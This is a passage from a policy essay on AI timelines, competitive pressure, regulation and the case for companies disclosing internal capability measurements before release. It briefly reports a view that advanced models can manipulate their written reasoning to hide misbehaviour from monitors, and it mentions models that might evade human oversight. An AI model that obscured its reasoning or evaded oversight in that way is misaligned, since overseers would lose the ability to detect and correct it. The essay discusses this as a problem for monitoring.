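Outsiders often learn what a model can do only when the company releases it. If a company meets a June milestone with an internal model and releases that model in September, the public finds out six months before March instead of nine. Even the company may have less evidence than it appears to. Kahn reported that Pachocki thought OpenAI could rely less and less on models' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour. Advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or complete some complex tasks without writing any.

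Tests that run out of difficult tasks cause a similar problem. In March 2026, Christiano wrote that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI arriving soon, and that people were "flying blind". A company that plans to start work only after a clear warning should therefore not treat the lack of one as reassurance.

Evidence of fast progress may also lead rivals to speed up. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered, and said that its security changes had caused costly delays to research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. A company that pauses alone bears all the expense and delay, and its rivals may use the time to catch up. Even Pachocki, who hoped for slowdowns, argued that developers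 need smarter models to defend against dangerous ones.

Rules that apply to every developer would reduce this disadvantage. OpenAI's *AI policy window* calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities, which could turn if-then commitments into law. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed combining joint action by developers with government measures to monitor them and change their incentives. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for an international effort to build the tools to manage the speed of development.

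Such tools take a long time to develop, so people should start on them early. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets. Someone eventually proposed cutting the bombers in half with a huge saw, so that the other side could see the result from its spy planes. He argues that people find such solutions only after thinking about a problem for a long time. Countries that began looking for a way to verify an AI slowdown only after a decisive milestone would probably have no method ready.

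Planners also react to short-term swings in opinion about AI. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected it to take another decade to make them work. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. Many other programmers had the same experience with Claude Opus 4.5. According to Wiblin, however, Epoch AI's index of general capabilities had risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024, two to three times as fast as before. People who followed the index would have had little reason to lengthen their timelines that autumn or to shorten them sharply that winter.

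These swings disrupt slow projects. A manager who cancels a 12-month security project during a pessimistic autumn and restarts it in January may lose its staff and have to begin again. An organisation can limit the damage by reviewing its plans on fixed dates and comparing results with expectations it wrote down earlier. Ord recommends spending less time on daily AI news. He also expects critics to treat the end of 2027 as a refutation of *AI 2027* and the people associated with it, although *AI 2027* presented the date as an illustration. Planners who publish a full range of dates are less exposed to such criticism.

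### Disclosing internal measures

Outsiders would get more warning if companies published internal measurements before releasing their models. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen which figures to publish and when. OpenAI promises to keep disclosing safety findings through incident reports, assessments of internal use and independent evaluations, but its legal duties are narrower. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers those duties under Californian and European law, applies to internal models only where they might evade human oversight. It does not obviously cover measurements of research speed.

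A fixed reporting schedule would prevent companies from staying silent about inconvenient results. If they reported every three months, outsiders would learn of a milestone within about three months of the company measuring it, even if the company never released the model. The most useful figures would be those on which rival forecasts differ, such as how often agents finish month-long research projects without help. Companies could give the details to an independent evaluator and publish only the rates, which would reveal less to competitors than a description of their methods.

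Wiblin identifies another measurement that could matter more than most benchmark scores: how much training models on tasks that a computer can check improves their judgement on messier work. AI companies do a lot of this training, but nobody outside the companies knows how large the improvement is. If it is large, more of the same training might be enough to automate research. Otherwise, AI could become superhuman at coding but remain mediocre at running a research programme. The companies may already know the answer from their own experiments, but publishing it could show rivals which kinds of training are worth copying.
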